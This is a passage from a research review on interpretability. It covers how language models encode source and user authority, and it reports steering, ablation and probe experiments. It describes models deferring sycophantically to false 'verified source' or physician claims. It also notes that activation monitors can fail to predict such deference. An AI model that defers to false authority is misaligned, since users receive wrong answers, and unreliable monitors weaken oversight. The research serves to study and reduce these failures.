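### Authority decoded, with little effect on the answer

In another experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Shih and colleagues fitted authority directions on facts about states and tested them on facts about countries, and vice versa. The directions separated high- from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The authority wording shifted source choice by 0.45 for countries and 0.49 for states, but swapping values along the directions at any one of the 28 layers shifted it by at most 0.04.

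This comparison changes both the task that the directions come from and the number of layers swapped, which drops from eight to one. Single-layer swaps were also weaker in the colour task, so the small effect does not show that the model makes no use of these directions. The experiment lacks a positive control, which would be a single-layer swap along the native direction. If that also moved source choice by only 0.04, the method would be too weak to test transfer. The researchers leave repeated swaps on these facts as an open question. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applied a stricter standard, drawing no conclusion from a steering test on reasoning traces after a check of the method failed.

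In the same experiment, adding redundant statements to the prompt, such as that each place is itself, reduced the authority gap from 0.45 to 0.12 for countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. Authority remained decodable, but the answers depended on it much less, even though no activations were edited. A monitor that reads authority from the activations would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will defer to the source.

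### Other studies of deference to sources

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested larger models by removing a direction, setting the activation's value along it to zero instead of swapping it. They compared notes that attribute a wrong answer to a "verified source" with notes in which the user claims to be a domain expert and gives the same answer. They fitted a source direction for the first kind of note and a user direction for the second. The table shows the change in wrong answers, in percentage points, after removing each direction.

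| Model | Source notes: source / user direction removed | User notes: source / user direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −70 / −11 | −17 / −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −78 / −9 | +8 / −16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64 / 0 | −37 / −34 |

Removing the source direction greatly reduced deference to sources in all three models, while removing the user direction did little. The two directions' effects were less distinct for user notes, where removing either one helped OLMo about equally. The directions have cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, so a small difference between them seems to have a large effect.

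These results suggest that the models depend on the activation component along the source direction to follow the false note. But removal sets that component to zero, which may not be its value in a prompt without a note, so removal could also disturb the model in ways that an interchange avoids.

A related direction, fitted on trivia, transferred to PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Removing it cut deference to wrong sources from 57% to 5% in Qwen3.5 and by 15 to 23 percentage points in three other models. Transfer was much better than from colours to materials, perhaps because the source notes in the trivia and PIQA datasets are so similar. Gemma-4 was an exception. Its direction tracked whether a note was present, but partly removing it hardly changed deference to wrong sources on PIQA (97.7% before and 97.1% after). Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models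 could still learn from correct sources after the removal.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, doubt that a general authority direction exists. They gave three models medical questions with a hint that "a person who is Board-Certified Physician" favours a wrong option. Wrong hints from a physician misled the models more than the same hints from medical students. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint and added it to the activations for the prompt without a hint. This reproduced 63 to 82% of the changed answers, but adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector.

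Each per-question vector also contains information about the suggested option, which averaging largely cancels. The researchers took the vectors from a late layer at which the logit lens already favours that option. A general push to trust the hint also has nothing to act on if the prompt contains no hint. These points do not explain why, in another of their tests, an edit using the average difference between a physician's and a student's hint barely changed answers on prompts that did contain a hint. However, that edit was of natural size and at one layer. Shih and colleagues also found such edits weak, but their averaged directions worked with larger edits or with swaps at several layers.

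The earlier paper *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) concluded that models do not represent a user's expertise at all. Joswin and colleagues attribute the difference between that finding and theirs partly to the earlier paper's prompts, where users describe their own skill level in the first person. This explanation fits the colour task, where "I am certain" had no apparent effect on Qwen.

### Other cases of decoding without control

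Researchers have found similar gaps in tasks other than source choice. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to find patients who needed urgent care among 400 written cases. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's own answers caught 45% of the urgent cases. Steering with SAE features corrected none of the 79 missed cases. The best steering vector corrected 19 of them (24%) but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 cases it had caught.

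The gap between the probe and the model's answers is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A better method of reading the answers raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The share of urgent patients also differed between the two sets of cases, with 132 of 200 in the cases written by physicians and 12 of 200 in the real messages, so a probe that only distinguished the two sets would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

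In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features and compared the features the probe weights most with those that most affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. However, the 27% came from removing 54 shared features, and removing 16 flipped 13%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only ones, but by a much smaller margin (12% compared with 8.5%).

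A model may use information even when steering along its direction fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), fixed steering did not correct a model's medical errors, but erasing the decoded information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model was using information there. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found that steering along a probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, even though the probes were nearly perfect. That study deliberately used a weak edit at a single layer, so the models may still have used the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which vectors make a model perform a task although the logit lens cannot detect the answer at any middle layer.

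Shih, Winnicki and Darve propose a more demanding test of causal use, which is whether later steps treat the edited value as what it is supposed to represent. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, writing it down after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state without changing the text. In 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under the other, the model applied the next move to the edited state, and changing the move changed the result accordingly.

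A similar test for authority could use a prompt in which one speaker makes false claims about both grass and snow. Raising the authority value once, where the prompt introduces the speaker, should make the model accept whichever claim the question asks about. If this change affected only the claim about grass, the value would be tied to that answer and would not represent the speaker's authority.
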